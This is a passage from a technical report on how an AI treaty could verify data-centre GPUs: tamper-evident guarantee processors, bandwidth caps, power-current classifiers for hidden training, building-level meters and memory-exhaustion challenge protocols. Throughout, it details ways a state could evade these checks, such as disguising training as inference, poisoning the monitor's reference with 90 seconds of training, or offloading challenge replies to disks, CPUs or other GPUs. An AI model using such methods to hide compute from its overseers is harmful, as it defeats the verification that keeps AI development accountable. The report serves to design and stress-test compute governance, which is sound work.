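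The United States would have the opposite worry about chips in Chinese buildings, where the owner has unlimited physical access. Manufacturers designed these environments mainly to keep out other software and dishonest system administrators. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne wrote that Nvidia did not claim its version was secure against sophisticated physical tampering, and that researchers still sometimes found ways to break such environments without touching the hardware. By June 2026, the environments were no better suited to treaty use. Gloria Z describes many published attacks. Some recover secrets by observing a processor's behaviour, and others intercept the connection between the processor and its memory. She thinks a state could fairly easily steal keys by intercepting that connection. She also thinks that manufacturers can fix many of the flaws, but that the present protection is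 unacceptable against a state.

Even if the environment's security holds, its report may cover too little. The report describes only one *virtual machine*, a software-defined computer that shares the hardware with others. The program that manages the virtual machines could start a second one for secret work, and the first would still produce a report showing nothing wrong. Gloria Z considers this a serious gap because even 1 per cent of a large site's GPUs could be enough for a banned training run.

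Joint installation would close this gap, because the pair would also install the managing program and lock it. Attestation could save the pair from coming back every month. Harack and colleagues suggest sending each machine a cryptographic challenge every few seconds, which would leave an owner little time to alter the hardware unnoticed. But chips break down so often that a missed reply would be weak evidence of cheating, and someone would have to go and inspect the machine.

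### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

Petrie and colleagues propose having hardware do the trusted party's job from inside the same enclosure as the chip. Their *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or FlexHEG, has two parts. A small *guarantee processor* sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can inspect the data and instructions that go in and out. A secure enclosure surrounds both of them and detects attempts to open it. For an inference-only agreement, the guarantee processor could carry a rule that blocks everything except the permitted model. It would accept a new rule only with the agreed signatures, and it could stop the AI chip if the owner missed a required update, which might be due every three months, for example.

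With this arrangement, the two sides need to trust only the much simpler processor that guards the AI chip, not the AI chip itself. Engineers can publish the processor's full design and check randomly chosen samples against it. They can also build it with older manufacturing methods, which make chips easier to inspect. Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting three processors from different manufacturers and settling disagreements by a two-thirds vote. An American, a Chinese and a neutral supplier could each provide one, so that a hidden function in any single processor could not change the result by itself.

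This doesn't make the supply chain safe. Either state might help design the enclosure and leave a weakness that only its own specialists know how to exploit, such as a spot that a certain kind of laser can get through. All parties would have to monitor the production of the processors and enclosures. That seems more feasible than monitoring TSMC's most advanced factories, but it is still a large undertaking.

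The enclosure is the harder part to build. A modern AI chip can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through a wall meant to keep out probes. A box around one chip is difficult to fit into existing servers. A box around a whole rack is easier to build, but it holds more parts that can fail and has to be opened for every repair. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four commercial devices held the highest rating in the US standard for protecting cryptographic hardware. They thought a state could probably defeat even the best enclosures.

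What the enclosure must do depends on its purpose. To catch a cheater, it only has to show that someone has opened it, since breaking into thousands of boxes without leaving a trace would be very difficult. To make forbidden use impossible even after a state abandons the treaty, it must disable the chip before an attacker can remove the guarantee processor. The first kind of enclosure would be enough in Greenland as long as guards and inspectors remained, but only the second would help after a seizure.

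FlexHEG is still a proposal with early prototypes. As of April 2025, one prototype monitored a chip from outside using detailed power measurements, which is far short of inspecting its data. Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027 and outlined a development programme costing $10 million to $100 million. They estimated that its four main projects would take at least 50 person-years in total, not counting the work of combining the parts. They expected a basic tamper-evident enclosure to take one to three years. Building the system into new AI chips, and having those chips replace older ones in advanced AI development, would take roughly four to eight years. In June 2026, Gloria Z still regarded trusted execution environments as closer to practical use than other hardware approaches.

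A version that engineers could add to existing servers would be the most useful for an early agreement. Petrie and Aarne favour replacing the network card, which already handles traffic between servers and which third parties can make. But someone would have to open each of the 125,000 servers, fit the new card, confirm that traffic can't bypass it and close the enclosure. Neither rival would want to leave that job to the other, so the same mixed pairs would probably have to do it, and they would need much longer than half an hour.

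## Can cable limits and outside sensors keep GPUs in permitted use?

A verifier that wants to control what is inside the servers needs technicians to open them. Controlling only the cables is less intrusive. A GPU needs data and electricity, and the verifier can restrict the data and measure the electricity without reading any of the owner's code.

Koopmanschap and Barten note that an electricity company can't tell a steady 10-megawatt AI load from other large loads by its size, and that the traffic typical of training stays on the internal network. So someone still has to install the verifier's devices on the site and protect them from tampering.

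### Removing the training network

An AI data centre usually has two networks between its racks. The front-end network carries prompts and replies, and occasionally a new model. The back-end network is much faster and is mainly for training. Each rack trains on different examples, and the racks must combine the changes they calculate to the model's weights before the next step. For a model with a trillion weights, each rack may have to send about a terabyte every few seconds.

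Inference needs the back-end network much less. The network is useful for moving the model's stored calculations for a long conversation between racks, but engineers could probably rewrite the software to keep each conversation within one rack or a small group of racks.

The AI Futures Project therefore proposes physically removing the back-end network. The verifier also has to cap traffic on the front-end network, because that network is fast too. At a rough estimate of a terabyte a second from each rack, it could send a trillion-weight update in about one second. The cap might be a rate limiter that the verifier owns on the rack's only data cable.

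Text would fit under a low bandwidth cap. If each of 72 GPUs in a rack generates 500 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, the rack sends 0.14 megabytes a second. Prompts can be much longer than replies, and newer chips are faster, so a few megabytes a second is a safer estimate. A cap of 10 megabytes a second would leave some room.

The verifier can enforce this cap without reading the traffic, so the owner's secrets and the users' messages stay private. Inspectors would still have to check that the rack has no second cable or radio link.

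### How much slower would training be?

Sending an update for a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, takes 100,000 seconds at 10 megabytes a second, or about 28 hours. If a training step normally takes 10 seconds, ordinary training would become about 10,000 times slower.

A cheater would use *low-communication training* instead. Each rack trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends the others a compressed summary of how its weights have changed. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights that participants trained this way over ordinary internet connections. They exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed each one to 1/146 of the size it would have been at four bytes per weight.

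With the same compression, an update for a trillion-weight model shrinks from 4 terabytes to about 27 gigabytes. Thirty training steps of 10 seconds each take 5 minutes, and sending the update at 10 megabytes a second takes about 45 minutes. If the rack stops computing while it sends, training becomes roughly ten times slower.

| Cap per rack | Time to send the compressed update | Slowdown of training |
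|---|---|---|
| 1 MB/s | 7.6 hours | About 90 times |
| 10 MB/s | 46 minutes | About 10 times |
| 100 MB/s | 4.6 minutes | At most 2 times |

A tenfold slowdown isn't much protection, because a million GPUs under the cap would still train about as fast as 100,000 without it. That is fast enough to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations within hours.

How large a slowdown to aim for depends on how many chips are hidden elsewhere. At the optimistic end of the AI Futures Project's estimates, only 0.1 per cent of the world's computing power would escape monitoring. A slowdown of up to a thousandfold would then be useful, because beyond that point training on the hidden chips would be faster. If 5 per cent escapes, roughly the share of leading chips that public tracing is likely to miss, a slowdown of more than twentyfold would add little.

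The tenfold estimate could be wrong in either direction. *Covenant-72B* reports a model broadly competitive with centrally trained ones of similar size, but that model is less than a tenth of the size assumed here. Its training also used only about 20 copies of the model, whereas a frontier data centre would have thousands of racks. Copies that train separately diverge, and there is little evidence on how well thousands of them can be combined. The developers also did not train the same model over a fast network for comparison. In a smaller controlled test, a 2-billion-weight model trained as 16 copies performed as well as the same model trained conventionally.

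Each rack must also receive the other racks' changes under the same cap, and the combined changes from thousands of racks would probably be harder to compress. But the methods are improving. If a cheater could exchange updates ten times less often without harming the model, the slowdown would fall to about twofold.

A cap also doesn't prevent training that fits inside one rack. The treaty proposal's estimate for 16 H100s implies that 72 of them would reach 10²⁴ operations in a little over five months without sending anything to another rack. Combining the cap with regular memory wipes could limit how much training a rack accumulates.

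### Making room for video

Video needs far more bandwidth than text. If a compressed high-definition stream uses about 5 megabits a second, 16 streams fill a cap of 10 megabytes a second. A rack that makes video for hundreds of people at once would need a cap of about 100 megabytes a second, which would barely slow low-communication training.

Some services mostly receive video. A model that operates a computer may receive continuous video of the screen, and one that controls a robot may need several cameras. Capping only outgoing data would not be enough, because a cheater can also use incoming data. In the split form of reinforcement learning described earlier, the small secret site has to send its updated weights back to the large permitted one, and a limit high enough for incoming video would also let those weights through.

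The simplest solution is to allow only text at capped sites. The parties could also keep video on a few separate racks and attach network taps there, but the verifier would then have to examine the traffic, which the cap was meant to avoid.

### Which readings can a verifier trust?

Measuring power draw can reveal training even if no data leaves the rack. Every training step ends with an update to the model's weights, which doesn't happen in inference. Memory speed is the main limit on this update, so the GPU's power draw usually dips briefly at the end of every step.

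Nvidia's GPUs already report their own power use, temperature and memory activity. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. Their classifier, which sorts new runs by comparing them with labelled examples, separated training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. The readings don't reveal the weights or the training data, and collecting them doesn't noticeably slow the GPU.

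This suits a cloud company that wants to know what its customers are doing, because the company controls the software that collects the readings. A state that owns its GPUs could change that software and replay old readings from inference while it trained a model. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their result holds only if the owner can't alter the readings at their source, a key in the hardware signs them, and secure boot protects the monitoring program. But a verifier who could rely on all three protections might as well have the chip attest which software it is running.

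A sensor outside the chip doesn't have this weakness. If it measures the current in the GPU's power cables, the owner can change that current only by changing what the GPU does. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a newer Nvidia data-centre GPU. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 per cent accuracy, even on models it had not been fitted to.

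Cheap sensors may be good enough. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded about 10 million samples a second, but accuracy fell by only 2 percentage points when they kept one sample in 256.

Both teams also disguised training as permitted work. The hardest disguises mixed small amounts of training into a lot of genuine inference. When the classifier had not been fitted to that kind of disguise, Rahman and Tajdari detected 43 to 87 per cent of it and Gargiulo and Kulp 48 to 88 per cent. Gargiulo and Kulp raised their figure to at least 98 per cent by adding a rule that flags the dip from a weight update. Their four disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent in the models they timed, which might deter a company but not a state with chips to spare.

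### Looking for anything undeclared

A classifier may fail on a disguise that its designers didn't anticipate. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead tried recording the declared work and flagging anything that looked different.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of electrical current on one H200 and divided the recordings into five-second windows. The detection model was fitted only to data from an idle GPU and from the two stages of inference, reading a prompt and writing a reply, with no examples of training. It still flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained hidden training, across five kinds of disguise.

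Kimpson then ran the model as a continuous monitor, which raised an alarm when three of five successive windows looked unusual. On the test day, the GPU repeatedly switched between declared inference and hidden training, for between 5 seconds and 4 minutes at a time. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds.

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
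|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | The chip's own readings | Current measured outside the chip | Current measured outside the chip |
| Hardware | Nine GPU types, up to eight GPUs together | One H200 | One H200 |
| Examples needed to fit the detector | Permitted and forbidden work | Permitted and forbidden work | Declared work only |
| Main result | 98.2% accuracy | 97% accuracy on new models | At least 99.9% of hidden-training windows flagged |
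| Hardest new disguise | 43–87% detected | 48–88%, or at least 98% with the extra rule | Did not test the other teams' hardest disguise |
| What the verifier must trust | The readings and the software that sends them | The probe | The probe and the recording of declared work |

The 99.9 per cent is not directly comparable with the other results. Kimpson didn't include the disguise that caused the other teams most trouble, or adjust any disguise to defeat the monitor. An operator can shape a GPU's power use considerably. In one informal experiment, an AI model wrote a working training program whose power use traced the outline of a reclining man. It would be harder to imitate inference closely enough to pass Kimpson's test while still training at a useful speed, but nobody has shown how much harder.

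Kimpson's comparison shows that classifiers fitted to one study's recordings can perform badly on another's. One classifier, fitted to Gargiulo and Kulp's ordinary recordings, missed every window of one kind of hidden training on Kimpson's GPU. Another, fitted to their recordings of disguised training as well, caught it but also flagged all the permitted prompt-reading as training. The two studies sampled and filtered the current differently, which may explain part of the poor performance.

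False alarms could be a serious problem at a large site. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would produce more than 11,000 an hour. The monitor raised none during declared inference, but the test included less than half an hour of it, so the true rate for inference could be as high as six an hour for each GPU.

Sampling would reduce the number of false alarms. If 1 per cent of GPUs were training secretly, a random sample of 300 would probably include at least one of them, as with false records, and probes on those 300 would produce about 34 false alarms an hour at Kimpson's overall rate. But the owner mustn't know which GPUs the verifier is measuring, so the verifier might have to put probes on all of them and choose in secret which recordings to examine.

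An alarm also means only that the GPU did something undeclared. Kimpson's monitor raised alarms almost continuously during scientific-style calculations unrelated to AI. The owner would have to declare every kind of work in advance, and inspectors would have to investigate the exceptions.

### Ninety seconds of training

The monitor's most serious weakness is the recording of declared work, called the *reference*. Kimpson used one part of it to fit the model, which scores each window by how unusual it looks. Kimpson then used another part to set the alarm threshold, at the score that only 5 per cent of that part's windows exceed.

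That second part had 340 windows, or about 28 minutes. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training (90 seconds), training made up just over 5 per cent of the set. The threshold rose to the level of the training scores, and the monitor missed every window of hidden training that shared the GPU with inference. It raised no additional alarms on declared work, so the verifier would have had no warning.

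Testing the monitor on known training might not have exposed the fault, because it still flagged more than 99 per cent of ordinary training, which looks less like inference than hidden training does. A useful test would need examples that closely resemble the declared work, so the verifier would still have to anticipate how training might be disguised.

An honest mistake can have the same effect. In one version, Kimpson fitted the model only to periods when replies were being written, but included idle periods when setting the threshold. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms. When Kimpson left idle periods out of both steps, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the idle time, which a verifier could hardly overlook.

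So while recording the reference, the verifier must know exactly what the GPU is running. The owner can't vouch for this because it is the party under suspicion, and the monitor can't check it because it has no trustworthy reference yet. The reference therefore needs a trusted set-up. A mixed pair of technicians could install the agreed software, watch the recording and take a copy away. Kimpson compares the problem with nuclear warhead inspections that check each warhead against a template, where the hard part is proving that the template is genuine.

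This set-up would take more than one visit. In an exploratory test, a reference recorded over a few minutes of one session wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of inference on other days. The technicians would therefore have to record on several days, cover every declared workload, and probably return when the owner wanted to run a new model. Kimpson also tested only one GPU. If a reference from one GPU doesn't work on another, a site with 100,000 GPUs would need 100,000 references.

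Trusting people for a few recording sessions is still easier than trusting guards for years. But if the technicians have already installed the permitted model and locked the software, the sensors would mainly detect later changes. They could replace some of the guards but not the technicians.

### One meter for the whole building

A single power meter at the building's supply would avoid the need for 100,000 probes. When thousands of GPUs train one model, they compute together and then wait together while they exchange data, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a site and wrote a program that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. The program detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate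 of 1 per cent. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

The team tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only making the amount of work per step extremely irregular hid most of the five-minute samples. After a full day, the program still caught at least 87 per cent of runs that used this method. In small training experiments, the irregular schedules needed 93 to 267 per cent more computing to produce an equally good model.

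These results are promising, but the power readings were all simulated. Other repetitive work, such as processing documents in bulk, can produce a similar rhythm and set off an alarm. Batteries between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm, and an owner might have a legitimate reason to install them because large swings in power use cause problems for the electricity grid. The verifier would then need a meter between the chips and the batteries.

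The method is also meant for training that uses much of the site. The smallest share of the AI load tested was 20 per cent, and small training runs and fine-tuning made up a tenth of the simulated load even when nobody was cheating. The secret run on 1,000 of 100,000 GPUs would probably go unnoticed among them.

The verifier could instead add up the energy the GPUs use and compare it with the declared work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much hidden work this check could miss on an A100, an older Nvidia GPU. The energy per operation varied about 25-fold, mostly with the precision of the numbers. An owner can therefore do the declared work in a way that needs less energy and use the energy saved for hidden work.

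In the worst case, the meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the chip's full capacity at the declared precision. The figure can exceed 100 because the hidden work may use less precise numbers, which the chip processes faster. This is an upper limit, but the team found a schedule that would hide at least 41 per cent. The upper limit fell to 5.9 per cent when the verifier could rerun the declared work and impose several other restrictions. Across 100,000 GPUs, that would still allow hidden work equal to the full capacity of 5,900 GPUs, nearly six times the secret run in the example.

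A cable cap may also make the building meter less useful. The rhythm in power draw is strong when all the racks wait for one another at every step. In low-communication training, they exchange updates only every few minutes or hours, so their steps would drift out of time and the peaks of some racks would fill the dips of others. The power swing of 1,000 racks is 1,000 times that of one rack when they work in step, but only about 32 times when they work independently. A verifier who uses a cap would probably want a meter on every rack.

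## How could software prove that a GPU is idle?

All the controls described so far need people or equipment at the site: an inspector at the plugs, technicians at the servers or a probe on a cable. In the December 2025 note, the author explored what a verifier could learn from data and questions alone, starting with the easiest claim, that a GPU is doing nothing. Someone in the building could check this by feeling whether the GPU is hot, so the author treated it mainly as practice for harder claims.

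The idea relies on AI models needing a lot of memory. The weights of Llama 3.3-70b take up about 140 gigabytes, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. If the verifier fills almost all of a GPU's memory with its own data and makes sure the data stay there, the owner has little room left for a model. The author calls this a *memory-exhaustion protocol*.

### What the protocol must achieve

In the author's simplest model, the prover has one computer with memory *S*, no disk and no second machine. It is a *Turing machine*, a theoretical computer that reads or changes one memory cell at each step, and it takes *f* steps a second. A channel that carries *B* bits a second connects it to the verifier, whose own computer has a hundred times as much memory. A good protocol meets three requirements:

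1. If the prover does forbidden work at any time during the test, the verifier reports it with a probability of at least 99 per cent.
2. The verifier never reports an honest prover.
3. The test no more than doubles the time or memory that the honest work needs, apart from a fixed start-up cost.

Every computation is forbidden unless it is the declared one or belongs to an agreed class of tolerated computations. For an idle GPU, that class is roughly everything the prover can do in 1 per cent of its memory. The guarantee therefore limits how much memory the prover can use, but not how much it can compute. A GPU with 100 gigabytes of memory could calculate at full speed within one gigabyte without breaking the rules, and one gigabyte is enough to run a model with half a billion weights.

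The author thinks this definition is too strict for permitted inference. A model computes many intermediate results on the way to a reply, and under this definition a prover that learned one of them would already have done something forbidden. The author considers it important to find a better definition but had none to offer.

The promise never to report an honest prover is also hard to keep on real machines. If a stored bit flips and the memory's error correction misses it, the honest prover's data no longer match. The parties would then need an investigation procedure like the one Cankaya proposes.

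### Sending 99 gigabytes and asking for them back

In the simpler of the author's two protocols, the verifier sends random bits that fill 99 per cent of the GPU's memory. At the end of the test, it asks for them back and compares them with the originals. The bits have to be random because the prover could compress anything with a pattern and use the freed memory. If the verifier generates the bits from a short seed, it must keep the seed secret, or the prover could delete the bits and regenerate them later.

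The author rounds an H100's memory up to 100 gigabytes and assumes that the channel carries 0.1 gigabytes a second. Sending 99 gigabytes then takes about 16.5 minutes, and returning them takes just as long.

This test works in the simple model only because the prover has nowhere else to store data. On a real server, the owner could copy the verifier's data to an ordinary disk, which would take 10 seconds at the author's figure of 10 gigabytes a second. The owner could then train on the GPU for a month and return the data when the verifier asked. Asking without warning wouldn't help, because the disk is 100 times faster than the channel and the owner could send the data straight from it.

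### Working in memory that is already full

Even a prover without a disk could do some work in the full memory. The verifier sees the data only at the beginning and the end, so the prover can change them in between as long as it restores them by the end. Computer scientists call memory used this way *catalytic space*, after chemical catalysts, which help a reaction and come out unchanged.

A computer can use full memory to help with a computation. Quanta Magazine's *Catalytic Computing Taps the Full Power of a Full Hard Drive* (2025) describes how Harry Buhrman, Michal Koucký and their colleagues discovered this in 2014, after setting out to prove the opposite. The machine doesn't have enough free space to keep a list of its changes to that memory, so each change must be easy to reverse.

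For example, suppose a prover wants to know whether a route leads from A to C through B, and the memory cells for A, B and C already contain the verifier's numbers 5, 8 and 2.

1. A road leads from A to B, so the prover adds A's number to B's, which makes 13.
2. A road leads from B to C, so it adds B's new number to C's, which makes 15. It notes the 15 in its free memory.
3. It undoes the additions in reverse order, and the cells again contain 5, 8 and 2.
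4. It repeats the whole procedure with A's number raised to 6. C now reaches 16.
5. It restores the cells once more.

The difference between 16 and 15 is 1, which is the number of routes from A to C. If there were no route, C would reach the same number both times. The prover needed free memory for little more than the two results.

Chmel, Dudeja and colleagues (2026) describe this method, which Cook and Pyne developed for large networks, in *Frontier Space-Time Algorithms Using Only Full Memory*. They consider it simple enough to use in practice, and say it takes longer than an ordinary search by at most a factor of some power of the logarithm of the network's size. That factor could still be large. For a billion points, the base-2 logarithm is about 30 and its square is 900.

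Catalytic space limits what the returned data can prove. The verifier learns that the prover did nothing that needs more than 1 per cent free memory plus 99 per cent borrowed memory. The author thinks borrowed memory is probably nearly useless, in which case this is almost as good as proving that the prover had only a gigabyte to work with.

The theory doesn't settle the question. According to *Fully Characterizing Lossy Catalytic Computation* (2024), a large full memory helps a machine with very little free memory at least as much as the ability to make random choices. But in that theory the full memory is exponentially larger than the free memory, while on the GPU it is only 99 times larger. The theory also leaves out the physical resources needed to restore the memory, as *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (2026) points out. None of these results is about training neural networks.

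Once a cheater has restored the verifier's data, anything it keeps must fit in the free gigabyte. Before then, it might use the rest of the memory for intermediate calculations, but it couldn't leave a large trained model there.

Catalytic methods have to work whatever the memory contains, but here it contains random bits, which might conceivably be more useful to the prover. The author's proof also assumes that they are not. A collaborator who specialises in catalytic computing judged this assumption to be correct, provided that some unproven but reasonable conjectures in complexity theory are true.

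### Short questions against a deadline

The author's other protocol replaces the long download with a short seed and adds a deadline.

1. The verifier sends 100 random bits. The prover puts them through a deliberately slow function that expands them into 99 gigabytes, and stores the result.
2. As often as it can, the verifier sends a fresh 100-bit challenge. The prover uses SHA-256, a standard hash function, to expand the challenge into a string as long as the stored one.
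3. The prover lines up the two strings and counts the positions where both have a 1. It replies with 0 if the count is even and 1 if it is odd.
4. The verifier reports the prover if a reply is wrong or takes more than twice the honest time.

In symbols, the reply is

*V(x₀, xₜ) = H(xₜ) · H_slow(x₀) mod 2*

where *x₀* is the seed and *xₜ* is the challenge. If the stored string were 1011 and the expanded challenge 0111, both would have a 1 in the third and fourth positions. The count would be 2, so the reply would be 0.

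About half the positions in the challenge string contain a 1, and the prover can't predict which. If the prover has deleted a gigabyte of the stored data, it can only guess the reply. A guess is right half the time, so one correct reply proves little, but the chance of guessing seven in a row is below 1 per cent. The verifier can work out the correct replies afterwards, or ask the prover for a proof that they are correct.

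The slow function prevents the prover from deleting data and recreating it when a challenge arrives. The author sets its difficulty so that recreating even 1 per cent of the data takes more than ten times as long as an honest reply and more than five times the deadline. The function can't be much slower than that, because an honest prover has to compute all the data once.

The challenge string also has to come from a proper hash function. Suppose the prover instead built it by adding together some of 100 fixed patterns, one for each bit of the challenge. The prover could work out the reply to each pattern in advance, keep those 100 bits, delete all 99 gigabytes, and still answer any challenge by combining the saved bits.

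Frequent challenges also make catalytic space less useful, because the prover would have to restore the data before nearly every reply. The author suspects the security claim should reflect this, for example by stating that the prover has little free memory *most of the time* or must regularly erase what it has stored.

### The timing on an H100

The author has not built the protocol or tested it on a GPU, and lists this work among the open problems. The times below are calculations from the author's rounded figures and published hardware speeds, not measurements.

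A Turing machine that reads a billion bits a second, one at a time, would take about 13 minutes to read 99 gigabytes. A GPU reads many cells at once, so at the author's figure of roughly 3,200 gigabytes a second, one pass over the memory takes about 0.03 seconds.

Generating the challenge string takes longer than reading the memory. Each SHA-256 hash produces 32 bytes, so 99 gigabytes need about 3.1 billion hashes. *Do AI GPUs Make Password Cracking Faster?*, by the password-security company Specops, gives a speed of 15.1 billion hashes a second for the H200, which has the same processor as the H100 but more memory. At that speed, generating the string takes about 0.2 seconds. The GPU can check each piece against the stored data while it generates the string, so an honest reply also takes about 0.2 seconds, and the deadline is about 0.4 seconds.

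The same hash rate gives an estimate of the start-up time. If recreating 1 per cent of the data is to take about 2 seconds, ten times as long as a reply, the prover must apply the hash about 1,000 times in a row to make each 32-byte piece. Filling the whole memory then takes about 3.4 minutes, compared with 16.5 minutes to send the data over the channel.

With a deadline of 0.4 seconds, a cheater could keep part of the stored string on a disk and read that part again for every challenge. At 10 gigabytes a second, it could fetch about 4 gigabytes before the deadline. That would free about 4 gigabytes of GPU memory for something else, in addition to the gigabyte that is free anyway.

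Faster data sources make the verifier's job harder. The memory attached to the server's main processor, or CPU, can send an H100 about 64 gigabytes a second over the usual connection. According to Nvidia, the direct links between H100s carry up to 900 gigabytes a second, or 450 in each direction.

| Where the cheater keeps the missing data | Speed | Fetched in 0.4 s | Fetched in 0.06 s |
|---|---|---|---|
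| Disk | 10 GB/s | 4 GB | 0.6 GB |
| The server's own memory | 64 GB/s | 26 GB | 4 GB |
| Another H100 | 450 GB/s | All 99 GB | 28 GB |

The last column assumes a challenge that the prover can generate almost instantly, so only reading the memory takes time. Such a challenge would help much more than a stricter deadline. If the verifier allowed only 10 per cent more than the honest time instead of twice that time, the disk could still supply about 2 gigabytes, because the cheater can also fetch data during the honest time.

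A strict deadline would also cause false alarms. Light in an optical fibre takes about a tenth of a second to travel from Washington to Beijing and back, not counting delays in the network equipment, so even an honest prover would miss a deadline of 0.06 seconds. The verifier would therefore need its own machine at or near the site to send the challenges and time the replies.

Monfared and colleagues use more lenient timing tests. They average response times over many rounds before deciding whether a GPU is working fast enough. One delayed message then has little effect on the result, but a cheater can also give a few slow replies and still pass.

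### Help from the rest of the building

The author names two ways the other parts of a server could help a cheater. The cheater could fetch stored data from the disk, which the author thinks the verifier can prevent by making the deadline short enough. The cheater could also give part of the calculation to the CPU, and the author calls the defence against this "fairly dicey".

The CPU is a problem because a cheater can split the calculation between it and the GPU. The CPU could keep several gigabytes of the stored string in its own memory, count the matching 1s there and send a single bit to be combined with the GPU's result, so the speed of the connection wouldn't matter. On the author's figures, a ten-core CPU performs about 3 per cent as many ordinary operations a second as the GPU, so it could handle about 6 gigabytes of the string before the deadline.

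Another GPU could do the same for all 99 gigabytes. The author mentions that several GPUs and the links between them matter in practice, but does not model them. Nvidia says its switches can connect up to 256 H100s, so a cheater may have many other GPUs to use. The verifier would have to test all of them at once and give each its own seed, because GPUs with the same seed would store the same data and one could answer for the others. The CPUs' memory and the disks would have to be full too. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* makes the same point about erasing data, since an attacker can move the data between disks if the verifier wipes them one at a time.

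A state might also build a special chip to answer the challenges. Bitcoin mining machines compute SHA-256 hashes thousands of times faster than a GPU, though existing ones can't run this exact calculation. Answering a challenge without storing anything takes about 3 trillion hashes, which a special chip as fast as a mining machine could compute before the deadline. The GPU would then be free for other work while the verifier still received correct replies on time.

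### Replacing the hashes with matrix multiplication

The author therefore suggests basing the challenge on matrix multiplication, the main calculation in neural networks. An H100 does this in specialised circuits called tensor cores. By the author's figures, these perform about 3,000 times as many operations a second as the CPU, so the CPU's share of the work would shrink from about 6 gigabytes to about 60 megabytes. Building a special chip that beats the GPU would also be much harder, because companies already spend billions trying to make faster chips for this calculation.

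Matrix multiplication would also occupy the parts of the GPU that a cheater wants to use. Specops notes that password hashing uses whole-number arithmetic and gains nothing from tensor cores, the circuits that make AI chips fast. A GPU answering SHA-256 challenges would therefore leave its tensor cores mostly idle and use only about 15 per cent of its memory bandwidth. A cheater who had moved 4 gigabytes of the stored data to disk might run a model with 2 billion weights in the freed memory while the ordinary cores computed hashes.

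Monfared and colleagues use matrix multiplication in one of their tests for similar reasons. The verifier sends a fresh random number, the GPU turns it into two matrices and multiplies them, and the verifier checks the result by combining some of its rows and columns. They argue that this work is difficult to pass on to CPUs, smaller GPUs or a remote cloud, but they present their tests as rough indicators of use, not as proofs.

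For the check to test the memory as well, the GPU would have to multiply the stored data itself. It could treat the 99 gigabytes as a square table with about 315,000 one-byte numbers on each side, and multiply that table by a challenge table with 315,000 rows and 16 columns. By the author's figures, this would take about 0.03 seconds, roughly as long as reading the memory. The challenge table would have only 5 million entries, which the GPU could generate almost instantly, so the deadline could be close to the 0.06 seconds in the last column above.

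This is only a rough design, and the author leaves open how to turn the protocol into a matrix multiplication. Someone would still have to show that a prover can't find a shortcut, and the verifier would have to allow for differences in how GPUs round their results. Even if it worked, in 0.06 seconds the server's memory could supply 4 gigabytes and another GPU could supply 28 gigabytes, so the verifier would still have to fill or disconnect all nearby memory.

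### Full power for no work

Even if engineers solve all these problems, the owner will have a GPU that can only answer challenges. It will be as useless as one that is switched off, but it will still use electricity. Kryptex's *NVIDIA H100 80Gb HBM3 GPU*, a page for cryptocurrency miners, lists a draw of 695 watts for an H100 computing a different kind of hash, close to the chip's maximum of 700. If the challenges needed about as much power, 100,000 GPUs would draw nearly 70 megawatts, about ten times their idle draw, before counting the rest of the servers.

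The author's limit on overhead covers time and memory but not electricity, so it doesn't restrict how much power the check uses. Monfared and colleagues acknowledge that hash puzzles use considerable power and produce considerable heat. They expect matrix multiplication to be more efficient, but it would still keep the GPU working.

Continuous challenges would also keep the GPUs drawing power, so the verifier would lose the best evidence a shutdown offers, a power reading of zero. With every GPU busy, 1,000 that were secretly training could easily go undetected by a building meter. The verifier would therefore have to rely on the challenges alone, and someone would still have to visit the site.

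Unplugging a GPU that is supposed to stay idle is therefore cheaper than running the protocol, and gives better evidence. The protocol could matter more for a GPU that spends most of its time on permitted work. The verifier might occasionally fill the GPU's memory for a few minutes, so that the owner couldn't build up a secret model there over weeks. Researchers have designed proofs of secure erasure for this purpose, some based on graphs. The author also sketches a far more ambitious scheme, in which the memory stays full of scrambled data while the chip does its permitted work.

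## What happened when memory checks were tried on real machines?

Long before anyone proposed memory checks for GPUs, computer scientists used them to find or remove malicious software on small devices. The devices were cheap sensors and controllers with no secure hardware and often only a few kilobytes of memory. A device could pass a check it should have failed if it computed faster than the designers expected or got help from another machine, and both problems also arise with GPUs.

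### From checksums to erasure

SWATT (2004) was an early form of *software attestation*, which checks the contents of a device's memory without relying on trusted hardware. The verifier has a copy of the expected contents. It requests a checksum, a short number computed from the whole memory, and times the reply. A device with altered memory might still compute the right checksum, but the extra steps would delay its reply.

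This assumes that nobody can compute the checksum faster than the designers' own program, and that the device gets no outside help. In 2009 other researchers published attacks on schemes of this kind. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) says the main problem was that SWATT's checksum and time limit were rather ad hoc. A later scheme had a security proof, but each check took so long that a cheater had time to recompute missing data.

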